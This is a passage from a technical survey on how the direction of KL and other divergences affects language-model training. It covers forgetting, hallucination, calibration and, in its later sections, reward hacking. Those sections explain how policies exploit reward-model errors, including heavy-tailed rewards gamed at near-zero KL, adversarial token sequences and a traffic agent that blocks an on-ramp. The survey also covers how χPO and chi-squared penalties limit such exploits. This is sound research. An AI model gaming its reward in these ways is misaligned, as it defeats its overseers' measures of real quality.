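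A model trained on its own text can still forget earlier skills. In *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers at Meituan and Nanyang Technological University trained Qwen3 models with GRPO, first on mathematics and then on open-ended chat. Without a KL penalty, the smallest model's average mathematics score fell from 45.9 to 4.1 during chat training. That stage ran for 600 to 800 steps and used a learned reward model instead of a right-or-wrong check, which may have let the models drift farther than in the earlier experiments.

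The same researchers calculated what a KL penalty costs in correctness when it applies to the prompts that earn the reward. Let q be the reference model's chance of a correct answer. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for others, the optimal chance of a correct answer is

Forward penalty: ½ [1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βq)]

Reverse penalty: σ(log [q/(1 − q)] + 1/β)

If the reference model's accuracy q is 0.4 and the penalty weight β is 1, accuracy after training is 63.2% with the forward KL penalty and 64.4% with the reverse. At β = 0.1, the figures are 94.2% and 99.99%. For small β, the forward penalty lowers accuracy by about β(1 − q) because it preserves the reference model's mistakes, while the reduction from the reverse penalty shrinks exponentially in 1/β.

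An alternative, CoKL, compares the two models only on their correct answers. It penalizes a change in the mix of correct solutions but not a rise in their total probability, so the optimal model always answers correctly and keeps the original mix.

In the chat experiment, the penalties applied only to a set of old mathematics prompts, so the chat answers could differ from the starting model's without penalty. The table gives average mathematics accuracy and chat reward.

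| Chat training | 0.6B, math | 0.6B, chat | 1.7B, math | 1.7B, chat | 4B, math | 4B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | −12.9 | 58.6 | −8.9 | 69.8 | −5.1 |
| No penalty | 4.1 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 56.0 | 49.1 |
| Reverse KL | 34.4 | 61.1 | 41.2 | 38.3 | 23.6 | 37.3 |
| Forward KL | 35.8 | 67.6 | 52.1 | 36.6 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
| CoKL | 36.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 38.1 | 62.2 | 51.3 |

Forward KL preserved more mathematical ability than reverse KL at every model size, though only barely in the smallest model. Reverse KL was worse than no penalty only in the 4-billion-parameter model. A poorly chosen β could explain that result, because β was tuned separately for each direction but only on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the best value for reverse KL was the smallest tested. The results therefore support only a limited version of Li and colleagues' claim that reverse-KL penalties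 make forgetting worse.

That claim is compatible with reinforcement learning causing less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, because the two comparisons concern different parts of training. Training on the model's own answers to the new task helps keep it close to its starting point. But once the model has begun to forget an old task, its own answers may no longer demonstrate the skill, so a forward-KL penalty on saved answers works better.

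## Whether mass-covering causes hedging and hallucination

Mass-covering can help a model retain old skills, but some researchers think it also makes models hedge and hallucinate. A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or goes beyond the source the model is working from.

"Hedging" can mean that a model spreads its probability over several answers, or that it says in words that it is unsure. Suppose someone asks three models for the birthdays of many people the models know nothing about.

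| Behavior | Entropy (nats) | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| Picks any of 365 dates with equal probability | 5.90 | 99.7% |
| Always gives March 7 | 0 | 99.7% |
| Always says "I don't know" | 0 | 0% |

The first model spreads its probability as widely as it can, but each response gives a single date and need not express doubt. A user would have to ask the same question repeatedly to notice the uncertainty. The model that always says "I don't know" has zero entropy, so low entropy does not mean that a model states guesses as facts. Zucchet and Linderman found that forward KL raises a student's entropy above its teacher's, but this finding concerns only the spread of probability.

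### How covering the data could produce false statements

The argument against forward KL starts with a model too weak to match its data. Suppose a prompt asks for the birthplace and birth year of any one famous physicist. Half the answers in the data are "Ulm, 1879" (Einstein) and half are "Copenhagen, 1885" (Bohr). The model can learn how common each city and each year is, but not which year goes with which city.

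Under forward KL, the best such model gives each city and each year a probability of 50%, so half its answers combine one man's birthplace with the other's birth year. Reverse KL is infinite for any model that ever produces such a combination, so the best model always describes the same physicist. It never makes a false statement, but it also never describes the other physicist. The minimum divergence is 0.69 nats in both cases.

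This argument is another form of the obstacle example from imitation learning, and it has been influential. ICLR Blogposts' *On LLM Knowledge Distillation* attributes hallucination in distilled models to forward KL, but its experiments measured only overlap with reference answers and similar automatic scores. The two directions differed little on these scores, with ROUGE-L at 0.346 for forward KL and 0.341 for reverse. *Identify, Isolate, and Purge* (2025) makes the same argument about models that answer questions about images, and uses reverse KL for that reason.

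### Learning from flawed text

In an older version of the argument, hallucination comes from the training data. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset for training models to summarize news. They found that 35% contained facts missing from the text the model would see. One headline placed a Microsoft software release on a Thursday, though the text named no day. A model that learns to assign probability to such headlines also learns to invent days for other articles.

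These headlines have a large influence on training because the loss, −log q(y), has no upper limit. Their average loss was 34.3, compared with 20.5 for headlines that the text supported. Kang and Hashimoto would rather minimize total variation, which never exceeds 1, but it is hard to optimize directly. They instead remove a share c of the data and prove that

(total variation)² ≤ ½ KL(remaining data || model) + 2c + c²

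Suppose a model fits 90% of the data perfectly and never produces the other 10%. Its total variation from the data is 0.1, but its forward KL is infinite. Removing that 10% from the data reduces the forward KL to zero, and the bound then guarantees a total variation of at most 0.46 from the full data.

Their method, loss truncation, first trains on all the data, so that a high loss becomes a useful sign of a bad example. It then skips the examples with the highest losses, which made up 60% of the total in the Gigaword experiment. To generate a headline, they sampled many candidates and picked one at random from the 10% with the lowest loss. Crowd workers rated how much of the information in each headline appeared in the article.

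| Source of headlines | Rating |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, sampling from all tokens | 2.96 |
| Ordinary loss, sampling from the two likeliest tokens | 3.29 |
| Ordinary loss, beam search (a search for likely sequences) | 3.51 |
| Loss truncation, choosing among the likeliest samples | 3.79 |
| Human-written headlines | 3.63 |

Beam search achieves two-thirds of the total improvement without any change to training. Kang and Hashimoto did not rate loss truncation and their method of selecting samples separately, so the rest could come from either.

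Loss truncation also keeps forward KL as its objective and changes the data. Changing the data suits this problem because the unsupported facts were in the training headlines. A model that fit those headlines perfectly would reproduce the unsupported facts under either direction of KL.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MixCE*, address both flawed data and the probability that models give to text no person would write. They combine two cross-entropies, with p as human text and q as the model:

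−η Σ p(x) log q(x) − (1 − η) Σ q(x) log p(x)

The second sum is reverse KL without its entropy term. Minimizing it alone would lead the model to produce only the likeliest text, so the first sum has to preserve variety. But nobody can calculate p(x) for human writing. The researchers therefore replace log p(x) with p(x), which turns the gradient into an average over human-written text:

Σ q(x) p(x) ∇log q(x) = average of q(x) ∇log q(x) over human text

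They then apply the weight q to each token instead of the whole text. The result is ordinary cross-entropy training in which each token has the weight

η + (1 − η) × (the model's probability for that token)

With η = 0.1, a token to which the model assigned 90% probability gets a weight of 0.91, while one assigned 1% gets 0.11. The model therefore learns less from low-probability tokens, much as under loss truncation. It is never scored on text it generates, so this approximation lacks the direct penalty for bad output that motivates reverse KL.

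In tests with GPT-2, people preferred text from models trained with MixCE when both kinds of model sampled from their full distributions. The advantage mostly disappeared with a tuned sampling method that discards unlikely tokens. The evaluation covered coherence, diversity and resemblance to human writing, so it does not show whether MixCE reduces false statements.

### What a model says when it doesn't know

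Lack of knowledge is a different problem from lack of capacity or flawed data. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that fine-tuning gives a model a default response to unfamiliar questions. When a training question is about something the model never learned in pretraining, the model cannot easily link it to the right answer. It can still lower its loss by learning the kinds of answers such questions usually have, and it then gives the same kinds of answers to other unfamiliar questions.

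In one experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the correct choices for unfamiliar multiple-choice training questions were B half the time and C the other half. On new questions, the model's predictions moved toward an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar.

A second experiment used TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When the researchers relabeled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know," the model instead gave that response more often as questions became less familiar. Putting the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions did not teach it to abstain selectively.

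All these models were trained with supervised fine-tuning, so the forward-KL objective was the same whether they learned to guess or to abstain. Reinforcement learning, which usually corresponds to reverse KL, also produced both behaviors. Kang and colleagues set the reward at 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so random guessing among four choices averaged −1.75. They then varied the reward for abstaining. With a reward of −3 for abstaining, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, and with a reward of 0 it increasingly abstained.

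The labels and rewards determined the results of these experiments. The direction of KL could still matter when a teacher sometimes abstains, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a teacher answers questions about people's birthdays. For each person, it says "I don't know" with 10% probability, gives each wrong date with 0.01% probability, and gives the right date the rest of the time. The student cannot tell the people apart, so it must use one distribution of answers for everyone.

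| Each wrong date under the teacher | "I don't know," forward-KL student | "I don't know," reverse-KL student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 21% |

The forward-KL student averages the teacher's distributions, so it gives a random date 90% of the time. The reverse-KL student avoids responses that the teacher is very unlikely to give for most people. That rules out any particular date, but not "I don't know", which the teacher might say about anyone. Mode-seeking therefore produces more verbal hedging and lower entropy here. If the teacher never abstains, however, both students pick dates at random.

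### Errors in a calibrated model

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a base model, one that has only been pretrained, will make errors even if its training data contains none. The proof assumes that the model is well calibrated in a limited sense defined below.

Their proof turns the model into a classifier. Let V be the set of valid responses and E the set of plausible errors, and let |V| and |E| be their sizes. The classifier labels a response valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. They test it on an even mixture of responses from the training distribution and randomly chosen errors. Without prompts, the result is

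model's error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the data give to the responses labeled valid. If nothing in the data distinguishes a true birthday from a false one, the classifier will do badly, so the model must either generate errors or have a large δ.

For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, a related lower bound on the error rate depends on how many facts appear only once in training. If these make up 20% of a training set of 100 million examples, the error rate is almost certainly at least 18% minus δ.

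The bound holds for any training objective. The direction of the KL divergence affects it only through δ, which cross-entropy training tends to keep small. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all responses labeled valid by the same factor, then renormalizing. As the factor moves away from 1, the loss changes at a rate equal in size to δ. If δ is not zero, a small adjustment would lower the loss, so δ should be near zero in a well-trained model. The entropy identity for forward KL rests on a similar argument.

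Reverse KL does not have this effect. The same adjustment changes it at a rate that depends on the average log ratio of model to data, and this rate can be zero even when δ is large. If the data contains no errors, reverse KL is also infinite for any model that makes them. Suppose 10% of the responses in the data are "I don't know." A model that always gives this response has a reverse KL of 2.3 nats and makes no errors. Its δ is 0.9, which cancels the rest of the bound.

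In principle, then, reverse KL could prevent hallucination by ruling out most of what the model might say. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work that finds a similar trade-off: for many kinds of language, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or miss some valid text.

Developers cannot use reverse KL this way in pretraining, because they cannot calculate the probability that a person would write a given text. In distillation they have the teacher model's probabilities, but the teacher sometimes assigns high probability to false answers, and reverse KL does little to discourage those.

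### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues offer a separate explanation for why hallucinations persist through later training. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading.

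They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. The second reward in Kang and colleagues' experiment works the same way with a threshold of 60%.

The incentive to guess comes from the reward, so it exists under both directions of KL penalty. Suppose a model's guesses are right 5% of the time, it cannot tell which ones are right, and the reference model guesses and abstains equally often. At β = 0.01, the optimum favors guessing by 148 to 1 under a reverse-KL penalty and by about 10 to 1 under a forward-KL penalty, so forward KL preserves more of the abstentions in this case. With a penalty for wrong answers, the optimum under both directions would favor abstaining.

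### Overconfidence under reverse KL

Reverse KL can also make a model too sure of itself. Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, explain how by looking at one token, m, separately from the rest of the vocabulary. Let p be the teacher's probability for the token and q the student's. Reverse KL then splits into two parts:

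KL(student || teacher) = KL over "m or not m" + (1 − q) × D

D is the reverse KL between the two models' probabilities for the other tokens, after rescaling each set to sum to 1. The student can reduce the second part by matching the teacher on those tokens, or by raising q so that they carry less weight.

The second part adds −q(1 − q)D to the gradient with respect to the token's logit. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this term pushes the logit up whenever D is above zero, even if q already equals p. The forward-KL gradient is q − p, which is zero once the token's own probability q matches p.

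If the student cannot remove the mismatch D, the upward push stops only when

log odds of m under the student = log odds under the teacher + D

If the teacher gives a token 60%, a mismatch of 0.5 nats raises the student's probability for that token to 71%, and a mismatch of 1 nat raises it to 80%. The same algebra applies when the token is wrong, so reverse KL can strengthen a mistake as well as a correct answer. A student that could match the teacher completely would not have this problem.

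Luong and colleagues compared objectives on the same fixed text, with students of 120 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The students' average confidence in their predictions was 0.75 with forward KL and 0.91 with reverse KL, which was higher than the teacher's. Reverse KL also produced less varied text, with 60% of word pairs distinct compared with 75.5% for forward KL.

The proposed remedy, diversity-aware reverse KL, replaces the factor 1 − q with a constant, so the student can no longer reduce the second part by raising q. For the smallest student, the average ROUGE-L score was 20.8 with this loss, 19.3 with reverse KL and 16.7 with forward KL. The share of distinct word pairs rose only to 62%, so the new loss recovered little of the variety that forward KL preserved.

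MiniLLM seems to show the opposite, reporting better calibration from reverse-KL training than from standard distillation. But calibration depends on accuracy as well as confidence. If a student is right 88% of the time, an average confidence of 91% is closer to its accuracy than 75% is. Forward KL can make a student underconfident by raising its entropy, and reverse KL might then correct this. Luong and colleagues did not compare confidence with correctness. MiniLLM also trained the student on its own text, so its better calibration might not come from the divergence.

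*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives some evidence that reverse KL makes predictions worse on ordinary text. A student with 546 million parameters had a cross-entropy of 2.42 nats after forward-KL distillation and 2.70 after reverse KL. The reverse-KL student therefore gave the actual next token 24% less probability, as a geometric average. Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes, but it also favors the forward-KL student, because forward-KL training minimizes almost the same quantity.

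Reinforcement learning may also harm calibration. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Both the objective and the data changed between the two stages, so the drop in calibration cannot be attributed to reverse KL alone.

### A direct test on factual questions

If mass-covering were a major cause of hallucination, switching from forward to reverse KL should make models more accurate on factual questions. He, Yen and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, using the same student, teachers and training text. The student, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, was trained on another 60 billion with equal weight on next-token prediction and on matching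 the teacher. The table gives accuracy on three sets of factual questions and one set of grade-school math problems.

| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SimpleQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction only | 56.7 | 25.5 | 8.7 | 40.4 |
| Forward KL, 7B teacher | 53.9 | 24.7 | 8.4 | 57.8 |
| Reverse KL, 7B teacher | 53.1 | 24.1 | 8.4 | 62.1 |
| Forward KL, 13B teacher | 54.2 | 24.7 | 8.1 | 52.7 |
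| Reverse KL, 13B teacher | 53.4 | 24.0 | 8.5 | 59.2 |

Reverse KL did not improve factual recall overall. It scored 0.6 to 0.8 points below forward KL on the two easier sets, and the results on SimpleQA were mixed. Next-token prediction did better than either, although it is also a forward-KL method. After every model received the same further training, forward and reverse KL remained within a point of each other on all three sets.

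KL direction mattered somewhat more when the student was randomly initialized. In that setting, moderate forward-KL distillation improved factual recall over next-token prediction, but recall declined when the teacher was weighted heavily, especially under reverse KL.

He and colleagues attribute most of the loss of factual recall to the teacher's uncertainty. They divided factual questions into five groups by the entropy of the teacher's prediction for the first token of the answer. By the end of pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the lowest-entropy group and 5% in the highest-entropy group. The facts it had not learned were therefore mostly those for which the teacher's predictions were a poor guide.

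For the least certain group, distillation with either KL direction pushed the student toward the correct token about half as strongly as next-token prediction did. Half of the distillation loss was itself next-token prediction, so the teacher added almost nothing to that push.

They also tried using the teacher only for the 20% of tokens where it was most certain, and training on the actual next token everywhere else. With reverse KL on the selected tokens, the average factual score was 29.3%, compared with 30.3% for next-token prediction. Reasoning scores were much higher than with next-token prediction. Switching the selected tokens to forward KL lowered factual recall by only 0.2 points.

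These results make it unlikely that mass-covering was a large source of factual errors in this setting. But accuracy counts abstentions the same as wrong answers, so a model that replaced half its errors with "I don't know" would have the same score. None of the experiments above both changes only the KL direction and counts abstentions, so they don't test the prediction that direction affects how often a model admits ignorance.

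### Confidence stated in words

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied models that end each answer with a numerical confidence rating. They used self-distillation with a teacher that has extra information, so the student can learn to state the teacher's certainty without having the information that justifies it.

The proposed remedy changes the target but keeps the same loss. The student attempts each question several times, and its success rate replaces the stated confidence both in its response and in the information given to the teacher. The table compares this method with ordinary self-distillation for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

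| Task and training | Stated confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, before training | 89.7 | 31.0 |
| Science questions, self-distillation | 97.2 | 49.1 |
| Science questions, corrected confidence | 38.2 | 50.0 |
| Tool use, before training | 97.1 | 64.7 |
| Tool use, self-distillation | 99.6 | 67.6 |
| Tool use, corrected confidence | 69.9 | 70.6 |

The researchers say that self-distillation worsens overconfidence, but the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in both tasks because accuracy rose more than confidence. In tool use, however, self-distillation made stated confidence less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. The chance that a correct answer had a strictly higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 9%. With corrected confidence, it rose to 56%.

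Ordinary and corrected self-distillation use the same loss, which the paper describes as reverse KL, so the direction of the KL cannot explain the difference between them. Changing the confidence target was enough to bring stated confidence close to accuracy in tool use and to turn overconfidence into moderate underconfidence on science questions.

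## Which divergences restrain reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured reward while doing badly on what the reward was meant to measure. Grading that rewards guessing is one source of it. The standard protection is to penalize the trained model for diverging from a reference model. A reward model usually learns from answers like the reference model's, so its scores are most reliable for those answers, and the penalty discourages the trained model from moving to answers that the reward model scores less reliably. How well this works depends on how heavily the chosen divergence penalizes answers that the reference model almost never gives.

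### The penalty for a rare exploit

Suppose the reference model gives an answer a probability of one in a billion, and the reward model badly overrates that answer. The trained model moves 10% of its probability onto it and scales every other answer down to 90% of its reference probability. The last column repeats the calculation for a reference probability of one in a trillion.

| Penalty | Calculation | One in a billion | One in a trillion |
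|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | ln(1/0.9) | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Reverse KL | 0.1 ln(0.1/10⁻⁹) + 0.9 ln 0.9 | 1.75 | 2.44 |
| Chi-squared | 0.1²/10⁻⁹ + 0.9² − 1 | 10 million | 10 billion |

Forward KL in effect penalizes only the probability taken from the other answers, so how rare the exploit is doesn't matter. The reverse-KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, and the chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself. Like KL, chi-squared divergence has two directions, and swapping the two models would make its penalty only 0.11.

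These numbers are not directly comparable, because a developer multiplies each by a β chosen for that penalty. It is fairer to compare how often the optimal model uses the exploit at a given β. The table assumes that the exploit earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0.

| β | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.002% | 6 in a billion |
| 0.05 | 95% | 33% | 11 in a billion |
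| 0.01 | 99% | Nearly 100% | 51 in a billion |

A forward-KL penalty keeps the exploit rare only if β is above 1, which also limits ordinary learning. If the reference gives a good answer half the time, and that answer earns a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, the optimal model gives it at most 71% of the time. A reverse-KL penalty with β = 0.1 lets the same answer reach 99.995% while holding the exploit to 0.002%. A chi-squared penalty with β = 0.25 lets the good answer reach 100% and holds the exploit to 3 in a billion. The ordering therefore holds under a change of units. Forward KL is the weakest of the three against rare exploits, and its optimum can include answers that the reference never gives.

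### Unlimited reward at almost no KL

Reverse KL can still fail if some errors in the reward are large enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the measured reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a score t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). They prove that when the errors make the measured reward heavy-tailed, some policies can get arbitrarily high measured reward while keeping reverse KL arbitrarily close to zero.

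The proof constructs such a policy. Let S(t) be the share of the reference's answers that score above t. Raise the total probability of those answers to c/t for some constant c, and scale the rest down evenly. The boosted answers all score above t, so they contribute at least (c/t) × t = c to the average reward. For large t, the reverse KL is at most about

(c/t) × log [1/S(t)]

For a heavy-tailed reward, log [1/S(t)] grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so this product shrinks to zero as t rises. Since c can be any number, the gain in reward can be too. The argument about scores also applies to language models because the construction multiplies the probabilities of all answers with the same score by the same factor, so the KL between the two models equals the KL between their score distributions.

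A second theorem shows that if the true value is light-tailed, a small reverse KL allows only a small change in its average. The policy therefore earns a very high measured reward while its answers are, on average, little or no better than the reference model's.

Suppose one answer in t³ scores above t, and take c = 10. The average reward then rises by at least 10 in every row below.

| Threshold t | New share of answers above t | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Chi-squared |
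|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.11 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.010 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

If the share above t fell exponentially, as e^(−t), the reverse KL would stay near 10 nats in all three rows. The forward KL would not change, because it depends only on the share of probability moved. A forward-KL penalty therefore fails in this way for any unbounded reward, even a light-tailed one. Chi-squared divergence can also fail, but only if the tail is so heavy that the reward has infinite variance.

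The Rényi divergences lie between KL and chi-squared, and their order sets how strongly large ratios count. Order 1 is KL, and order 2 is the logarithm of 1 plus chi-squared, which is 16.1 nats in the one-in-a-billion example. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the measured reward finite for many heavy-tailed rewards where a KL limit does not. In the paper's experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, higher orders also kept the measured reward closer to a trusted one than KL did.

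### The tails of real reward models

*Catastrophic Goodhart* also examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Kwa and colleagues used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

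Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. Producing the best sequence they found 1% of the time would add about 0.026 to the average reward, at a reverse KL of 13.35 nats. That is a small gain for such a large divergence, though a stronger search might find better exploits.

Another theorem shows that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value rises without limit as β approaches zero. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent. They cite experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023) in which training against small reward models eventually made answers worse, which they suggest happened because the errors were linked to quality. For example, suppose the error is zero except on answers whose true value is within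 one unit of average, where it is large but averages to zero. The highest-scoring answers will then mostly be these mediocre ones, and selecting for ever higher scores will never raise the true value by more than one unit.

The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, not that training finds them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about tails in a setting without training. If a measure's errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

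Reverse KL can fail for a different reason if the exploit is not rare under the reference. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a reference model that imitates a trusted person by Bayesian prediction. In an unfamiliar situation, such a model must assign some probability to many actions the person would never take. If one of them has a probability of one in a thousand, a policy can take that action every time at a reverse KL of 6.9 nats. Staying close to the imitation therefore does not guarantee staying close to the person, and more training data helps only extremely slowly.

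### Why chi-squared limits reward errors

A short inequality explains the appeal of chi-squared. Let e(y) be the reward model's error on answer y. Its average under the trained model is

Σ π(y) e(y) = Σ π_ref(y) × [π(y)/π_ref(y)] × e(y)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

√(1 + chi-squared) × (the root-mean-square error on the reference's answers)

A developer can reduce the second factor by collecting more preference data. The first limits how much larger the error can become when the model changes. Suppose the root-mean-square error is 0.01. A one-in-a-billion answer could be overrated by as much as 316 without pushing the error above that figure. A model that gives this answer 10% of the time would then overestimate its average reward by 31.6, which is exactly the inequality's limit. KL gives no such limit, because reverse KL can be small even when the ratio is huge.

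Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build a preference method on this inequality. Chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO, changes one function in the DPO loss. DPO uses log u, where u is the ratio π/π_ref, and χPO uses

φ(u) = u + log u

By the f-DPO derivation, this corresponds to a penalty that adds chi-squared (with a factor of ½) to reverse KL. The KL term is included because f-DPO excludes plain chi-squared. The same guarantee holds for any positive KL weight up to the chi-squared weight. χPO also clips the difference between the winner's and loser's terms.

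The new function limits how far probabilities can rise. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.05, the optimal model under χPO can make an answer at most about 21 times as likely as the reference model does. Under DPO, the limit is e²⁰, or about 485 million times.

The guarantee compares χPO with any other policy π*. Let C be the average of π*/π_ref over the answers of π*. C equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of π* from π_ref, and it measures how poorly the reference's data covers π*. With n preference pairs and a suitable β, χPO's true reward is lower than π*'s by at most a constant times √(C/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. The constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The corresponding guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy the language model could represent, even when π* is well covered. The χPO result assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry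 model and that the language model can represent the optimum.

In an example from the paper, the reference model gives a safe answer with reward 0.5 half the time. Two other answers each have a probability of 1 in 2,000, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The preference data contains neither, and the learner wrongly treats the zero-reward answer as the good one. At β = 0.05, the DPO optimum gives the zero-reward answer 96% of the time, while the χPO optimum gives it about 0.5% of the time and the safe answer 99%.

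Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO, which acts as a forward-KL penalty, does not solve the problem. Huang and colleagues show theoretically that this combination also fails on a version of the example, and that it lacks a guarantee like χPO's unless the set of available models is convex, which is unrealistic for language models.

They tested χPO on summarization with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and the table averages three random seeds.

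| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The methods are indistinguishable at the standard setting (first row). χPO holds up much better under longer training or a smaller β, but the same β is a stronger penalty under χPO, and its models stayed closer to the reference model. The experiment therefore shows that χPO is less sensitive to poor settings, but not that it beats DPO when both are well tuned.

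### Comparing visited states instead of actions

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its case for chi-squared divergence on a definition of reward hacking. Under this definition, a measured reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behavior of a base policy, which serves as the reference model. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy.

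Let r be the correlation, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus an unrelated part with variance 1 − r². By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument, the average of the unrelated part can rise by at most √((1 − r²) × chi-squared), so

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)]

If r = 0.8 and chi-squared is 1, any proxy gain above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees a real improvement.

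The chi-squared divergence in this bound compares occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. The usual RLHF penalty compares only the actions in the states that the trained policy reaches. These two measures can differ greatly when small changes accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step took similar actions to the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

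Laidlaw and colleagues tested both choices in five environments. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and an unpenalized policy learned to block an on-ramp so that cars on the highway could move freely. The pandemic proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns, and the glucose proxy rewarded cheap treatment. In a small grid world, a robot could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that made every tomato look watered. The RLHF test used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, using the best β for each penalty. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

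| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared, states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
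| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

In most environments, changing what the penalty compares mattered more than changing the divergence. In the glucose environment, comparing states as well as actions raised the KL result by 24.5, and then switching from KL to chi-squared added only 1.3. When the penalty compared actions alone, chi-squared did slightly better in two environments and slightly worse in three. Chi-squared had its clearest advantage in the grid world, but only when the penalty included states. It also tended to work over a wider range of β.

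For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two comparisons are equivalent, so the RLHF column shows only the effect of the divergence. Chi-squared led KL by 0.13 in that column, where the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. Comparing states could matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools, because their actions change their later inputs.

### When the penalty blocks improvement

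Stronger penalties restrain good discoveries as much as bad ones. Suppose the reference solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, and a correct solution earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.05, the optimal model solves it almost every time under a reverse-KL penalty, but only about 0.2% of the time under χPO's penalty. No divergence from the reference distinguishes a rare breakthrough from a rare exploit. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states that a KL penalty "bounds how much the policy changes, not the direction of that change."

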